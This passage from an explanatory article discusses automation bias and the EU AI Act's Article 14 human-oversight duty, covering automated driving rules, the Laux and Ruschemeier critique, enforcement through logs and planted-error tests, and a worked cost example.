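For cars, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out the approval procedure for automated driving systems. As adopted in 2022, it provides for a "remote intervention operator" outside the vehicle, who may not drive it. While the vehicle is stationary, this person may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes.

Automation bias is a clear risk in this arrangement. The Commission adopted these rules two years before the AI Act became law. If it revises them, it must take Article 14 of the Act into account, and it could require manufacturers to test how often operators confirm an unsafe manoeuvre.

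### The case against a duty of awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 awkwardly makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias. The bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, as do many of its causes, including tiredness, heavy workloads and poor training. In the traffic example, the software company could design a clear screen but have no say in whether the city leaves one operator in charge of 200 junctions.

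They suggest reading the two duties together, so that the training and support a deployer must provide would include help with automation bias. The provider can also influence the workplace, because Article 14 lets it specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on the number of junctions per operator, and deployers must follow a system's instructions for use. If a similar duty applied to a driverless taxi company that both builds the software and runs the remote assistance centre, the division between provider and deployer would matter less.

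Enforcement is harder, because awareness is a state of mind. An operator who accepts one bad suggestion may have been biased, or may have looked carefully and misjudged the traffic. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and that recreating a workplace in an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and records, including how quickly people made decisions.

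Someone must also know what the right decision was. In one of their examples, hiring software invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80 per cent, but the employer may still consider the process fair. The same difficulty arose with the novice drone pilot's request, on which even the certified pilots disagreed.

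The duty could also encourage poor design. A provider might just add a notice about automation bias, or display doubts about every suggestion so that people reject more of them. The provider can then say it has discouraged over-reliance, while the deployer and the people affected bear the consequences of wrongful overrides.

Suppose such warnings raise the catch rate from 10 to 30 per cent but also raise the wrongful override rate from 2 to 25 per cent. With the invented figures from the first section (an error rate of 1 per cent, a loss of 100,000 per uncorrected error and 1,000 per wrongful override), the extra catches save 200 per case and the extra overrides cost about 228. The warnings would reduce the one bias that the Act names but increase the overall loss by about 28 per case.

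### What a duty can still achieve

A legal duty can change what companies build and teach even if nobody can measure awareness. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their design, including how people will oversee them. An inspector can use the documents to check whether operators can see the evidence behind a suggestion and have a practical way to reject it. The inspector can also ask the deployer whether its staff have been trained. Neither check requires proving what an operator was thinking, and without the duty a company could leave out the documentation, the design features and the training to save money.

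Records can also reveal poor checking even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a traffic operator accepts 60 suggestions in half an hour, and the log shows that they opened the street cameras for only six. If the cameras were the only way to see the junctions, the operator did not check the other 54, even if they knew about automation bias. The Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, whereas the US Transportation Department keeps AI prompts and outputs for seven days.

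Bias is also hardest to prove in a single decision. A regulator can test whether a control room works by planting known errors, which gives it the many decisions that Laux and Ruschemeier say are needed. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. The cost is easier to justify for a control room that supervises thousands of vehicles.

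However, a company could have complete documents and well-attended courses while its staff still missed many errors, as Skitka's students did after their lesson. The duty is therefore more useful if authorities enforce the requirement that oversight be *effective* and treat awareness as only one means to that end. Laux and Ruschemeier favour this reading and reject the idea that a provider has done enough if its measures don't make overseers aware.

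They also want the technical standards that support the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to reject good advice. Those standards are late, which is one reason legislators postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, where it could explain what deployers have to do about automation bias. For cars and drones, the equivalent details would have to go into the vehicle and aviation rules.
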